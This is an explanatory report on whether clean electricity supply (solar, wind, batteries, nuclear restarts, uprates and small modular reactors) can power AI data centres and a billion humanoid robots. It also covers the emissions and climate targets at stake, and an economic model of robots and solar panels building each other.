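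China installed nearly 370 GW of new solar capacity in 2025, so its policies have a large effect on the world total. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) describes how China replaced fixed long-term tariffs with competitive auctions in June 2025. Developers rushed to finish projects before the change, and installations slowed afterwards. US solar additions also fell, but India's renewable additions grew by almost 60%, and those of sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East and North Africa doubled, though from low levels. Falling midday electricity prices are a more lasting problem. Where they already drop below zero, another solar farm earns little without more storage or more demand at noon.

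The calculation also assumes that every new solar panel powers the machines. In 2025, low-carbon generation rose by 887 TWh and world electricity demand by 849 TWh. That left only 38 TWh to replace fossil fuels, which still generate about 18,300 TWh a year.

If solar had to supply the machines, replace all that fossil generation and cover ten years of ordinary demand growth at 1,050 TWh a year, it would need to generate about 54,000 TWh. That would require 4.3 doublings instead of 3.3 and take 13 years instead of ten. If yearly additions grew by 11%, it would take about 21 years instead of 15. Competition for panels would therefore delay automation by several years, but a lasting slowdown in solar growth could delay it by decades.

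Wind could supply some of the power, since turbines generate at night and often produce the most in winter. Developers added about 160 GW of wind capacity in 2025, nearly 40% more than the year before. But wind output has grown more slowly than solar. Solar and wind combined grew by 18% in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*. At that rate they would double every 4.2 years.

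### Storage for nights and dull weeks

Even if solar panels generate as much electricity in a year as a data centre uses, they produce little for perhaps 16 hours a day, while the data centre runs day and night. Supplying a constant load of one gigawatt through those hours takes 16 GWh of storage, and two-thirds of the electricity passes through a battery.

The world is far from this level, though it is catching up quickly. Ember estimates that 250 GWh of batteries went into service in 2025, 46% more than the year before. If they charge and discharge once a day, they can shift about 91 TWh a year to other times of day, or 14% of that year's new solar output. Chile and Australia installed enough to shift more than half of their new solar output. The IEA puts the power rating of new batteries at almost 110 GW, so the average one can run at full power for a little over two hours, which is enough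 to cover an early-evening peak but not a whole night.

Running a billion humanoids on solar power around the clock would take about 6,700 GWh of storage for the nights. Installing that much storage would take 27 years at 2025's rate, or six years if installations kept growing by 46% a year.

Cost is no longer the main obstacle to overnight storage. Battery costs fell by 20% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, or 56% over the two years. Suppose a large battery now costs $125 per kilowatt-hour of storage, lasts 15 years and has to earn its investors 7% a year. If it discharges every night, it adds about 4 cents to each kilowatt-hour that passes through it. The 16 GWh battery for a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $2 billion, compared with $40 to 50 billion for the data centre itself.

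Long spells of poor weather are much harder to cover. If cloud halved solar output for a week, five times a year, the data centre would be short of 84 GWh each time. A battery large enough to fill the gap would cost $10.5 billion. Each kilowatt-hour from it would cost about $2.70, because the owner would have to recover the battery's cost from five uses a year instead of 365.

Seasonal changes in solar output are even harder to manage. Germany generates only around a fifth as much solar power in December as in June, and no affordable battery can store a summer's surplus until winter.

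RethinkX proposes building far more panels and turbines than an average day requires, so that even a dull winter day yields nearly enough power. The system would then need fewer batteries and would produce a huge surplus on good days, which RethinkX calls "SWB Superpower" (for solar, wind and batteries) and expects to be almost free. This approach works best in sunny regions, where output varies least through the year. The surplus is less valuable than it sounds because machines that run on it would stand idle whenever there is none, and that pays only if the machines are cheap.

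### Why data centres want firm power

Idle time costs the owner of an AI data centre far more than electricity does. The chips and buildings of a one-gigawatt centre cost about $1 million an hour whether they run or not, while electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $60,000 an hour.

Technology companies are willing to sign long contracts for nuclear power because reactors run at night, in winter and through still, cloudy weeks. Fuel is also a small part of a reactor's cost. The World Nuclear Association finds no general decline in performance among reactors more than 40 years old, and expects many to run for 60 to 80 years.

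A single reactor cannot power a data centre continuously on its own, though. At the average capacity factor of 83.7%, it loses about a sixth of its possible output, much of it during planned stops for refuelling and repairs. The data centre still needs the grid or backup generators during these stops. The nuclear contract mostly provides a predictable amount of low-carbon power, with gaps that the operator can schedule months ahead.

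### Nuclear projects in late 2026

The quickest way to get more nuclear power is to reopen recently closed reactors. US companies are trying this at three sites with a combined capacity of 2.25 GW and backing from Microsoft and Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*.

| Reactor | Capacity | Closed | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
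| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | 2022 | Fuel loaded, final tests to come |
| Crane, Pennsylvania (formerly Three Mile Island 1) | 835 MW | 2019 | Due back in 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | 2020 | Awaiting regulators' approval |

Palisades is the most advanced of the restart projects. Its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel at the end of August 2026 but stopped in September after a fuel assembly tilted out of position. Engineers took two weeks to design and build a machine to retrieve it. By 30 November all 204 assemblies were in place and the reactor was in "cold shutdown" (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). Holtec still has to test the safety systems, heat the reactor, start the nuclear reaction and connect to the grid. The US energy secretary expected the plant to restart in 2026 (Combs, *Palisades power plant will restart before end of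 year, Chris Wright says*, 2026), which now leaves little room for another delay. Opponents point to the plant's recent incidents and have promised to keep fighting the restart.

Crane's owner, Constellation, says the restart is ahead of schedule. Regulators finished their environmental review in September, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026), and the government has lent the company $1 billion. Duane Arnold has a federal loan of up to $1.9 billion and will sell most of its power to Google, according to Stan's *US lends $1.9bn to restart Duane Arnold for Google* (2026).

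Companies are also paying for "uprates", which are equipment upgrades that let an existing reactor produce more. Under 20-year contracts, Constellation will add 890 megawatts for Google and 190 megawatts for Amazon (Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*). The Google deal is worth $4.3 billion, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*, or about $4,800 per kilowatt. Like reactor restarts, uprates avoid the slow process of finding a new site and connecting it to the grid.

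Together, these restarts and uprates would provide 3.3 GW. At a capacity factor of 90%, they would generate 26 TWh a year, enough to run three large data centres or to supply 0.7% of the electricity for a billion humanoids. Few recently closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart, and uprates can add only a limited amount of capacity to each reactor, so any large expansion has to come from new plants.

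### Small modular reactors

Many technology companies hope to get new nuclear power from small modular reactors (SMRs), which typically produce 300 megawatts or less. A plant with twice the output needs less than twice the concrete and staff. SMRs give up this advantage of size in return for standard parts that a factory can make in large numbers. The savings depend on building many identical units, so the first ones will probably be expensive.

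The leading Western project is at Darlington in Ontario, where Ontario Power Generation (OPG) plans four 300-megawatt BWRX-300 reactors. Construction began in April 2026 with a budget of C$20.9 billion, including C$7.7 billion for the first unit, according to nuclear-news' *Who'll pay for overruns on the Darlington small modular reactor?* (2026). That is C$17,400 per kilowatt for the whole project and C$25,700 for the first reactor. OPG budgets only C$4.4 billion for each of the other three, partly because the first unit's budget includes shared facilities and partly because OPG expects to learn from building it.

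On 10 November OPG announced that the first reactor would miss both its budget and its target date of October 2030. Keefer (2026), in *OPG Acknowledges the West's First SMR Is Behind Schedule*, quotes the company as blaming unfinished engineering by the designer, GE Vernova Hitachi. OPG expects to have most of a new estimate ready by mid-2027. Supplying a billion humanoids would take about 1,500 such reactors. Trouble with the first unit does not prove that the tenth will be expensive, but Western SMRs are very unlikely to supply much power before the mid-2030s, because other buyers will want to see the first one work.

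China and Russia are further ahead with small reactors. Each operates one (Russia's is on a floating platform) and is building another. Even so, nearly all the reactors under construction in both countries are large.

### Building reactors in the West and in Asia

Western countries have built very few large reactors in recent decades, and those have been slow and expensive to build. The two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia took a little over ten years each, and their combined cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. In France, Flamanville 3 took 17 years to reach the grid, and its cost quadrupled to about €13 billion.

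China's Zhangzhou 2 reactor reached the grid in 2025 after 62 months of construction. The World Nuclear Association credits standard designs and a continuous building programme for this speed. Crews that finish one reactor move on to the next, and suppliers have enough orders to keep their factories open. A Western utility that builds one reactor in a generation has to train the workforce again and often changes the design partway through.

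South Korea's advantage is now more in cost than in speed. It used to build reactors in around five years, but Shin Hanul 1 and 2 took about ten years each, partly because of extra safety checks and a government that wanted to phase out nuclear power. Estimates of construction costs in South Korea and China are usually between $2,000 and $3,000 per kilowatt before interest. Vogtle cost more than $15,000 per kilowatt, including financing.

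The cost of nuclear electricity depends heavily on who builds the plant. Repaying Darlington's original budget over 40 years at 7% interest would cost about 17 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly 12 US cents, before fuel and staff. On the same terms, repaying a plant that costs $3,000 per kilowatt would cost only about 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

The world once built nuclear power much faster. In the 1980s, yearly additions briefly passed 30 GW, when the world generated about a third as much electricity as it does now. The same effort relative to today's grid would add over 90 GW a year, and about five years of building at that rate would supply a billion humanoids. This is good evidence against a physical limit on nuclear power. But the countries that built those reactors had trained crews, busy factories and a long list of approved projects, and most of them no longer have any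 of these.

The more recent record is much weaker. Over two decades, operators started 104 reactors and closed 101, and nuclear capacity outside China fell by about 27 GW, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). Some closures, including four of the seven in 2025, were avoidable political choices, but such choices are still a risk for investors.

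Governments' present targets would bring nuclear capacity to 1,457 GW by 2050, enough to power two billion humanoid robots. But only 82 GW of that is under construction, and another 114 GW is at the planning stage. No company has yet proposed a project for 559 GW of it.

Even China now gets far more new electricity from solar than from nuclear. It has 37 reactors under construction with a capacity of about 42 GW, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. If each takes about five years to build, they will add about 8 GW a year, enough to generate 63 TWh annually. The solar panels China installed in 2025 alone should generate about 410 TWh a year, even at the low world-average capacity factor. Nuclear power could supply a large part of an automated economy's electricity after 2040, but it seems unlikely to lead the expansion before then.

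### Whether flexible machines need firm power

Firm power would matter much less if machines could stop whenever the weather was bad, and many technically could. A data centre can postpone training a new model, an AI agent working overnight can finish a few hours late, and a robot can build up a stock of parts in sunny weeks. Other work has to happen on time, such as caring for a patient or answering a waiting customer.

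For most of this equipment, it is harder to judge whether stopping is worth the money. The one-gigawatt data centre can get through a week of halved solar output in three ways. The gas figure is based on a turbine that costs $1,500 per kilowatt and runs only in such weeks.

| Response to a dull week | Cost per kWh of shortfall |
|---|---|
| Draw on a battery kept for such weeks | $2.70 |
| Leave half the chips idle | $1.00 |
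| Run a standby gas turbine | $0.25 |

Pausing work is cheaper than buying a battery that sits unused for most of the year, but a standby turbine is cheaper than either, if the owner can get one. Pausing at night is not worthwhile, because running on a battery then adds only about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Older chips are an exception, because an owner loses little by switching them off once newer models have made them less valuable.

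The data centre would pay about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour on average if it used solar power at 4 cents, batteries overnight and gas for 5% of the year's electricity. That is well below the cost of power from a new Western reactor, but probably above that of a reactor built at Chinese prices. The figure applies to sunny places. Northern Europe would need a lot of wind power, long power lines or more backup, so the case for nuclear power is stronger there.

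Idling a robot loses about as much money per kilowatt-hour saved as idling a data centre. A $20,000 humanoid that lasts five years costs $4,000 a year and, on RethinkX's assumptions, uses 3,650 kWh a year. If it would otherwise work around the clock, idling it wastes about $1.10 for every kilowatt-hour saved. The loss is somewhat lower in practice because a resting robot doesn't wear out its joints. Still, an owner with enough work for the robot would normally run it through the night on stored solar power.

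Robots have the advantage of carrying their own batteries. A billion humanoids with 2 kWh each could store 2,000 GWh. That is eight times the grid and other storage the world installed in 2025, and nearly a third of what the fleet would need overnight. A robot that works a single daytime shift could charge mostly around noon and would need little firm power.

Computing work is easier to move than robots' work, since a company can send a computing task to another continent in a fraction of a second, but the receiving site must have free chips. A company that moved its computing between three sites to follow daylight, running each for eight hours a day, would need three times as many chips as a single site running all day. It would save on batteries, which cost a twentieth as much as the data centre, but spend far more on computers.

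These figures understate the value of a small amount of flexibility, because it can get a project connected sooner. Projects totalling more than 2,500 GW, including power stations, storage and data centres, are waiting in queues for grid connections around the world. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could allow up to 1,600 GW of these projects to connect in the near term. A one-gigawatt data centre that agreed to pause for 50 hours a year would waste about $50 million of equipment time. If its chips were already installed, waiting a year for a connection without that condition would waste about $9 billion.

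## Automation and decarbonisation targets

Climate targets require solar farms, wind farms and reactors to replace coal and gas, and an automated workforce would use clean electricity needed for that replacement. In 2025 clean generation grew by 38 TWh more than demand, while fossil fuels generated about 18,300 TWh. At that rate, replacing fossil generation would take almost 500 years.

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, an increase of about 70 TWh, according to the IEA. If their use had stayed level and the same clean power stations had still opened, clean power would have replaced 108 TWh of fossil generation. This is nearly three times the actual amount, but only 0.6% of all fossil generation.

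The effect on emissions depends on whether the power stations would have opened anyway. Suppose a country generates 100 TWh a year from coal and builds solar farms that yield 20 TWh a year. If demand stays level, coal generation falls to 80 TWh. If new data centres use the solar power, coal generation stays at 100 TWh and the country emits about 19 million tonnes more carbon dioxide (CO2) than it would have without them. But if developers built the solar farms only because the data centres' owners promised to buy the power, coal generation would have stayed at 100 TWh without the data centres too, so they have not added to emissions.

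Most real projects probably fall between these cases. A contract is more likely to produce extra clean power where developers lack money than where they lack grid connections. If the queue for connections is crowded, a solar farm for a data centre may take the place of one that would have replaced coal.

Retiring all fossil generation by 2050 would require clean output to grow by about 730 TWh a year more than demand. Demand is rising by 1,050 TWh a year, so clean output would need to grow by 1,780 TWh a year, twice the increase in 2025. Replacing all human work over 20 years would add another 200 to 1,250 TWh a year to that requirement, making it about 10% to 70% larger.

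### Yearly purchases and hourly emissions

A company can buy as much clean electricity as it uses in a year and still cause emissions every night. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 million kWh a year, and its owner might buy that amount from a solar farm. If the solar farm covers a third of the data centre's use as it happens, the other 584 million kWh comes from the grid after dark. At 500 grams of CO2 per kWh, a plausible figure for a mix of gas and coal, generating it emits 292,000 tonnes a year.

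By day, the farm supplies its surplus 584 million kWh to other customers. If this displaces power as dirty as the grid power used at night, it cancels out the night's 292,000 tonnes of emissions. If the region already has more solar power than it can use at noon, the surplus displaces nothing and those emissions remain. Either way, the company can report zero emissions from its electricity, because the usual "market-based" accounts count contracts over a whole year. "Location-based" accounts ignore the contracts and apply the average emissions of the local grid.

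Google has matched its yearly electricity use with renewable purchases since 2017. In 2020 it set the much harder goal of using carbon-free power at every hour by 2030. Measured hour by hour, only about 66% of the electricity it used in 2024 was carbon-free.

The other large technology companies chose targets for total emissions. In 2019 Amazon set a target of net zero emissions by 2040, which means removing as much carbon as it emits. In 2020 Microsoft promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, and Meta promised net zero emissions, including those of its suppliers, by 2030.

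Emissions then rose. By 2024 Google's were 51% above their 2019 level, as the company counts them for its target, and Microsoft's were 23% above their 2020 level. Amazon's rose by 6% in 2024, to 68 million tonnes. Much of the increase at Google and Microsoft came from suppliers that make chips, steel and concrete, so clean-power contracts could not prevent it.

### How much data centres and robots would emit

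The IEA expects emissions from data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total. Its central forecast is that data centres will use 1,193 TWh that year, which implies about 290 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the doubling starts from 2025, the present figure is about 360 grams. Emissions per kilowatt-hour would therefore fall by only a fifth in ten years, while data centres' electricity use would grow to two and a half times its present level.

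On-site gas generation could account for a noticeable part of these emissions. If it meets 9 to 20 GW of demand in 2030, as the IEA expects, and emits 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it would add roughly 40 to 90 million tonnes a year. Owners who have paid for turbines will also be reluctant to retire them early.

Robots get less attention from climate campaigners than data centres, and their owners face less pressure to buy clean power. Wood Mackenzie pointed out in its robot forecast that most robots run on ordinary grid power and have no low-carbon mandates. If grids emit 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, roughly today's world average, the 363 TWh it forecasts for 2035 would cause 163 million tonnes of emissions. At 550 grams, closer to China's average, emissions would be 200 million tonnes. If the grid were as clean as the IEA's forecast implies for data centres in 2035, emissions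 would be 105 million tonnes. All three estimates are probably too high, because the electricity forecast is an upper-range one.

The IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?*, part of its 2025 outlook, projects energy-sector emissions of 35 billion tonnes in the mid-2030s, down from a peak of just over 38 billion. Data centres and robots together would account for about 1.5% of the mid-2030s total. The economic growth that AI brings could easily have a larger effect on emissions.

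| Source of emissions | Energy per year | CO2 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in 2035 | 363 TWh | 105–200 million tonnes |
| Data centres in 2035 | 1,193 TWh | 350 million tonnes |
| AI-led growth in 2035, IEA estimate | 6–19 exajoules | 350–1,100 million tonnes |
| AI-led growth in 2035, bp estimate | 15% of world demand | 5,700 million tonnes |
| Machines doing all present human work | 4,000–25,000 TWh | 1,800–11,300 million tonnes |

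The figures for AI-led growth assume that the extra energy produces as much carbon per unit as the world's current average. The bottom row assumes today's average grid emissions of 450 grams per kilowatt-hour. The upper end of that row is 30% of present energy-sector emissions, which would make the climate targets far harder to reach. Powering the machines with purpose-built solar farms and reactors would avoid nearly all of those emissions.

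AI could also prevent emissions. Existing applications could save 13.5 exajoules of energy by 2035. At today's average emissions per unit of energy, that would avoid nearly 800 million tonnes of CO2, more than twice what data centres would emit. But these applications are unlikely to save that much by then.

### Efficiency against growth in AI use

Most models that climate researchers use for long-term scenarios do not represent AI separately. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added it to the Global Change Analysis Model, which simulates markets for energy and land and the emissions that result. The team works at KAIST, a South Korean university, but modelled only the United States. In each year,

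electricity for AI = amount of computing × electricity per unit of computing.

The model calculates the amount of computing from incomes and prices. In the baseline, a 1% rise in income increases demand for AI computing by 2.5%, and a 1% rise in the price of AI computing reduces demand by 0.7%.

The baseline also assumes that computing never becomes more efficient. AI data centres then use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, or a tenth of US electricity. The 2030 figure looks high for one country, since the IEA expects AI data centres to use 465 TWh worldwide that year.

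Kim and colleagues then tested two scenarios for computing efficiency. In the "Rapid" scenario, the computing done per kilowatt-hour doubles every 2.34 years until 2035. Electricity use falls so low that they considered the result implausible and treated it as a stress test. In the "Slow" scenario, efficiency improves by about 180% a decade, the long-run rate for Nvidia's chips, and electricity use falls by less.

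Varying how strongly users respond to price changed electricity demand by at most 5% in either direction. The response to income mattered far more. When a 1% rise in income increased demand for computing by 3.5%, AI's mid-century electricity use was about 150% above the baseline, or roughly 2,100 TWh.

This account of what decides the outcome is useful, but it assumes slow growth in AI use and incomes. The baseline holds efficiency fixed, so the rise from 420 to 830 TWh means AI use only doubles in 20 years. It has recently been growing many times faster. Full automation could also raise incomes much faster than the model assumes. If the economy grew by 18% a year, as in Korinek and Suh's scenario, AI use would grow by 51% a year at the baseline response to income. Efficiency improves by only 34% a year even in the Rapid scenario, so electricity use would grow by about 12% a year instead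 of collapsing.

Kim and colleagues conclude that price measures alone would have limited influence on AI's electricity demand. That seems right, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. A carbon tax of $100 a tonne would add 4.5 cents to a kilowatt-hour from an average grid. An hour of AI work that uses 2.5 kWh would therefore cost about 11 cents more, and few employers would give up AI over that. The tax would add around 9.5 cents to a kilowatt-hour from coal and almost nothing to one from solar, so it could still reduce emissions a great deal by leading owners to change supplier, even if they use no less electricity.

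### Electricity growth and warming in the IEA's scenarios

Evans describes three main scenarios in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*. The current policies scenario includes only measures already in force or in law. The stated policies scenario adds firmly developed plans, but does not assume governments will keep every pledge. The net zero scenario shows how the energy system would have to change for warming to be 1.5C in 2100.

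The main scenarios changed little from the 2025 edition, so its electricity figures are still a reasonable guide. Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) reported that world electricity demand would rise by around 40% by 2035 under both current and stated policies, and by more than 50% on the path to net zero. Demand grows fastest in the net-zero scenario, which has the least warming, because cars, furnaces and boilers switch from burning fuel to using clean power. Rising electricity demand conflicts with climate targets only when coal and gas supply the increase.

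Data centres and robots would cause only a small part of that growth. Under stated policies, world consumption rises by nearly 1,000 TWh a year until 2035, according to Power Magazine. Data centres would add about 70 TWh a year and robots at most 30, together about a tenth of the total. Electric vehicles and industry are among the other causes.

Evans reports that CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025 and that renewables should become the world's largest energy source in the early 2040s. *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the IEA has also raised its nuclear forecast. But the world remains on course for at least 2.4C of warming. *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (Beer, 2026) reports that fossil fuel demand falls only incrementally in four of the IEA outlook's five possible futures.

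The Hormuz crisis has made importers want electric cars and domestic renewables so that they need less foreign oil and gas. But Boshell (2026) notes in *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?* that worries about security are also prolonging the use of coal in some countries. Expensive gas has led several Asian and European countries to burn more coal for electricity, and the IEA expects the power sector's emissions to rise by 1% in 2026 before levelling off in 2027.

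### Whether AI put net zero out of reach

In October 2025, Wood Mackenzie's *Global power demand surge puts net zero by 2050 out of reach* put the world on course for 2.6C of warming. The report emphasises an AI boom, but most of its evidence concerns other things. No major economy was on track for its 2030 targets. Electric cars were selling slowly in the United States and Europe, demand for petrochemicals was strong, and the US government was favouring fossil fuels. To reach net zero, spending on the transition would have to rise by 76% in the United States, 36% in Europe and 29% in China.

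AI's effect is clearest in forecasts of gas demand. Wood Mackenzie raised its forecast for 2050 by 180 billion cubic metres and linked the increase to AI. Burning that much gas would emit about 340 million tonnes of CO2 a year, less than 1% of the energy sector's current emissions. The company also estimated that data centres used 700 TWh of electricity in 2025, far above the IEA's 485 TWh, but even the higher figure is under 2.5% of world electricity consumption. The 2050 target would still be out of reach for the other reasons if every data centre closed.

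Wood Mackenzie sells advice to energy companies, but researchers without that commercial interest are also pessimistic. *Global Energy Outlook 2026*, from the US research institute Resources for the Future, compared the long-term outlooks that agencies and companies published in 2025 and found no plausible path to limiting warming to 1.5C in them. Two of the scenarios that reached 1.5C, from BNEF and Equinor, repeated work from earlier years. In the IEA's scenario, warming passed 1.6C before coming back down.

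Wood Mackenzie thinks the world could still limit warming to 2°C by reaching net zero around 2060. That would take $4.3 trillion of investment a year, and energy investment would have to rise from 2.5% to 3.35% of world GDP within a decade. Automation could make this easier if it made the economy richer and construction cheaper, or harder if the new wealth was spent on machines that ran on gas.

### The post-growth argument for restraint

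Post-growth economists want rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth and aim for human wellbeing within ecological limits. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply this view to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that economic activity is hard to separate from environmental damage, and that humanity has already crossed seven of nine "planetary boundaries", which mark safe limits for pressures such as climate change and water use. They also argue that efficiency would not solve the problem, because of the rebound effect, and that if AI led to explosive growth, the scale of production would outweigh any savings.

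O'Neill and colleagues therefore propose limits on the energy data centres use, "compute budgets" that ration computing, and taxes that make energy-intensive applications worthwhile only if they bring comparable benefits. They also criticise the research on AI and the environment because, although over 80% of studies are favourable, most look at particular applications and leave out the effects on the whole economy. This criticism is fair, since the growth AI might cause is a larger risk than data centres' own emissions, which are small, and is harder to measure.

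Read goes further and says that robots will certainly cause "far more GHG emissions" than the manual workers they replace. On today's grid, an adult-sized robot working 2,000 hours a year would cause about 0.3 tonnes of CO2 through its electricity use and another 0.2 tonnes through its manufacture. A worker with a 30 km daily round trip in a petrol car emits 1.1 tonnes from the commute alone. So, before counting its computing, the robot could reduce emissions if it replaced someone who drove to work, but not if it replaced someone who walked. Computing at 2.5 kWh per labour-hour would add 2.3 tonnes, which supports Read's conclusion for work that needs a lot of AI. Clean electricity would remove most of these emissions.

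Read also denies that production can grow without increasing carbon emissions, citing the economist Tim Jackson. The record since then counts against such an absolute claim. Solar output has grown tenfold in a decade, and CO2 emissions may have peaked while the world economy was still growing. But emissions still have to fall a long way to reach net zero, and post-growth economists have a stronger case about how quickly that can happen in a growing economy. For emissions to fall by 2% a year while GDP grows by 3.3%, emissions per dollar must fall by about 5% a year. If GDP grew by 18%, they would have to fall by 17% a year. A very fast expansion of clean power might achieve that for electricity, but cutting emissions that quickly from cement, steel, aircraft and farms would be much harder.

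These numbers are a stronger argument for limiting carbon than for limiting computing. Cutting data centres' electricity use by a tenth in 2035 would reduce energy-sector emissions by about 35 million tonnes, or 0.1%, and would restrict solar-powered centres along with gas-powered ones. A carbon cap would also cover the mines, factories and flights of a larger economy. It would not protect rivers or forests from those mines, so O'Neill and colleagues' case for limits on other resources still holds even if all electricity becomes clean.

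O'Neill and colleagues argue that the main barriers to cutting emissions are political and economic, since the world already has the technology it needs. If so, better inventions from AI will not be enough to cut emissions. A carbon cap also needs political support, and governments would be under pressure to loosen it if it delayed a rapid rise in income. If they kept the cap, automation could use only the clean power not needed to replace fossil fuels on schedule. The speed of automation would depend on how quickly clean supply could grow, but the cap would not limit its eventual size.

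## Whether robots and solar panels can sustain growth together

Robots might speed up the growth of clean power by making solar panels, whose electricity would run the robots and help make more of both. Derek Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, worked out when this loop can keep going.

Lemoine, an economist at the University of Arizona, points out that earlier models of automation generally leave out the energy robots use. In those models, robots replace workers and can build more robots, so output can keep growing without new inventions. The economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, for example, showed in 2017 that this happens if each extra robot can produce sufficiently more than one further robot. But scarce energy would tend to stop this growth, because a factory that doubles its robots on the same electricity supply can't run them all.

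A defender of the older models could reply that robots can produce energy too. That may be true, but it needs an argument, because producing energy also takes energy.

### Energy as an input to production

Lemoine adds energy to a standard equation for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × E^c

Y is the output of everything except energy. L is human labour, K is capital (machines and buildings), and E is the energy left after the energy industry has used what it needs. A is productivity, which rises when people invent better ways to use the same inputs. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output.

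In his simulations, Lemoine sets a to 0.70, b to 0.25 and c to 0.05. He bases c on energy's share of the value of US output, which is about 5%. Doubling energy alone would raise output by only 3.5%, since 2^0.05 is 1.035, though output would still be zero if E were zero.

For most of the analysis Lemoine holds A constant. Any lasting growth in output per person then has to come from energy.

### Four energy sources and the growth they allow

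| Source | How people get more energy | Output per person in the long run, without new inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Harvested (wood, crops) | More work on the same land | Falls |
| Mined (coal) | More mines, and more work in each | Steady |
| Tapped (oil, gas) | More wells | Steady or falling |
| Manufactured (solar panels) | More panels | Steady, falling or growing |

Biomass holds an economy back because the supply of land is fixed. As the population grows, each person has less land to draw energy from, and only technical progress can make up the loss. Coal avoids this problem because miners can open new pits and get more from old ones. Energy can then keep pace with population, so even slow technical progress raises living standards.

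Unlike coal, oil is pushed out of the ground by pressure, so extra workers don't increase the flow from a finished well. Producing more oil means drilling more wells, which takes energy. If labour and machinery are poor substitutes for that energy, and each well yields too little, the economy can't reinvest enough to maintain its energy supply, and output per person shrinks. Lemoine also finds that if energy substitutes easily for other inputs and is very productive, drillers can use up deposits faster than anyone finds new ones.

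Like oil wells, solar panels take most of the effort at the start, but they are made in factories, so there are no deposits to run out of. Of the four sources, only solar panels can drive growth by themselves, and they can do so in two ways. The first requires that panel factories can easily substitute energy for labour and capital. In Lemoine's simulation of this case, with panels twice as productive as the minimum, output per person grows by 0.2 to 0.3% a year. In the second, robots make both the panels and more robots.

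In a May 2025 version of the paper, Lemoine also argued that societies may have needed coal and then oil to become rich enough to develop solar power. The December version omits most of that argument.

### Energy return and the net energy cliff

All these outcomes depend on energy return on energy invested (EROI), the energy a source produces over its life divided by the energy used to obtain that energy. Beck (2026), in *Photovoltaics beyond the panel*, estimates that a kilowatt of rooftop panels in Central Europe takes about 1,700 kWh to make and install. It yields around 33,000 kWh over 30 years, so its EROI is about 19.

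*What Do EROIs Measure?* (Norway and Cavalié, 2026) gives the share of gross output left for everything else as (EROI − 1) / EROI. An EROI of 20 leaves 95%, 10 leaves 90%, 5 leaves 80%, 2 leaves 50%, and 1.1 leaves only 9%. At an EROI of 1, all the energy goes into getting energy. Researchers call this the "net energy cliff" because the share falls slowly at first and then very steeply as EROI declines.

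If machines needed 25,000 TWh a year, the high estimate for replacing all human work, power stations would have to generate more than that to deliver it. They would have to generate 26,300 TWh at an EROI of 20, 31,250 TWh at 5, 50,000 TWh at 2, and 275,000 TWh at 1.1.

### When the loop grows

Robots could use solar energy to build more robots and panels. For example, imagine an economy with 100 panels and 50 robots, where each panel yields one unit of energy a year. Making panels uses 25 units and 25 robots, making robots uses the same amounts, and people use the remaining 50 units for everything else they want. A tenth of the panels and a tenth of the robots wear out each year.

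| Productivity of panel-making and robot-making | Panels made | Panels lost | Robots made | Robots lost | Change in both stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 | +10% |
| Half as high | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A quarter as high | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | −5% |

With high productivity, the economy starts the next year with 110 panels and 55 robots. Everything is 10% larger, including the energy left for people, so dividing energy and robots the same way produces another 10% growth. This continues each year without new inventions. At a quarter of that productivity, the economy starts the next year with 95 panels and 47.5 robots, and it keeps shrinking each year.

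In Lemoine's model, growth lasts only if the stocks of robots and solar panels grow at the same rate. If only the robots multiplied, each would have less energy to work with, and extra robots would soon add almost nothing. Extra panels would likewise do little for growth without robots to use their power.

Growth also depends on how much people consume. Suppose robots and energy contribute equally to output, so that what each workshop makes is proportional to √(robots × energy). If productivity were halved, the economy would grow by 4% a year if people put the 50 units they consume into the loop instead. If productivity fell to a quarter, both stocks would shrink by about 3% a year even if people did this.

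Lemoine's condition for growth takes this choice into account. In his general version the weights on robots and energy can differ. With equal weights it simplifies to

p × r > 4 × (d + w) × (d + v)

Here p and r are the productivity of panel-making and robot-making, w and v are the shares of panels and robots that wear out each year, and d is the rate at which people discount future wellbeing, which Lemoine puts at 1.52% a year. In the high-productivity example, p is 0.8 and r is 0.4, so the left side is 0.32, compared with 0.053 on the right. If both productivities halve, the left side falls to 0.08, which still meets the condition because people this patient would choose to reinvest more than half their energy. If they fall to a quarter, the left side is 0.02 and the loop fails.

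### What the condition means for solar power

Lemoine also states his results in terms of EROI, but measures it differently from most researchers. He adds the energy invested in making panels at a given moment to the resulting increase in energy supply, then divides the sum by the energy invested. In the example, 25 units go into panels and supply rises by ten, so his EROI is 35/25, or 1.4. His EROI is 1.0 when the economy stands still and 0.8 in the case where it shrinks.

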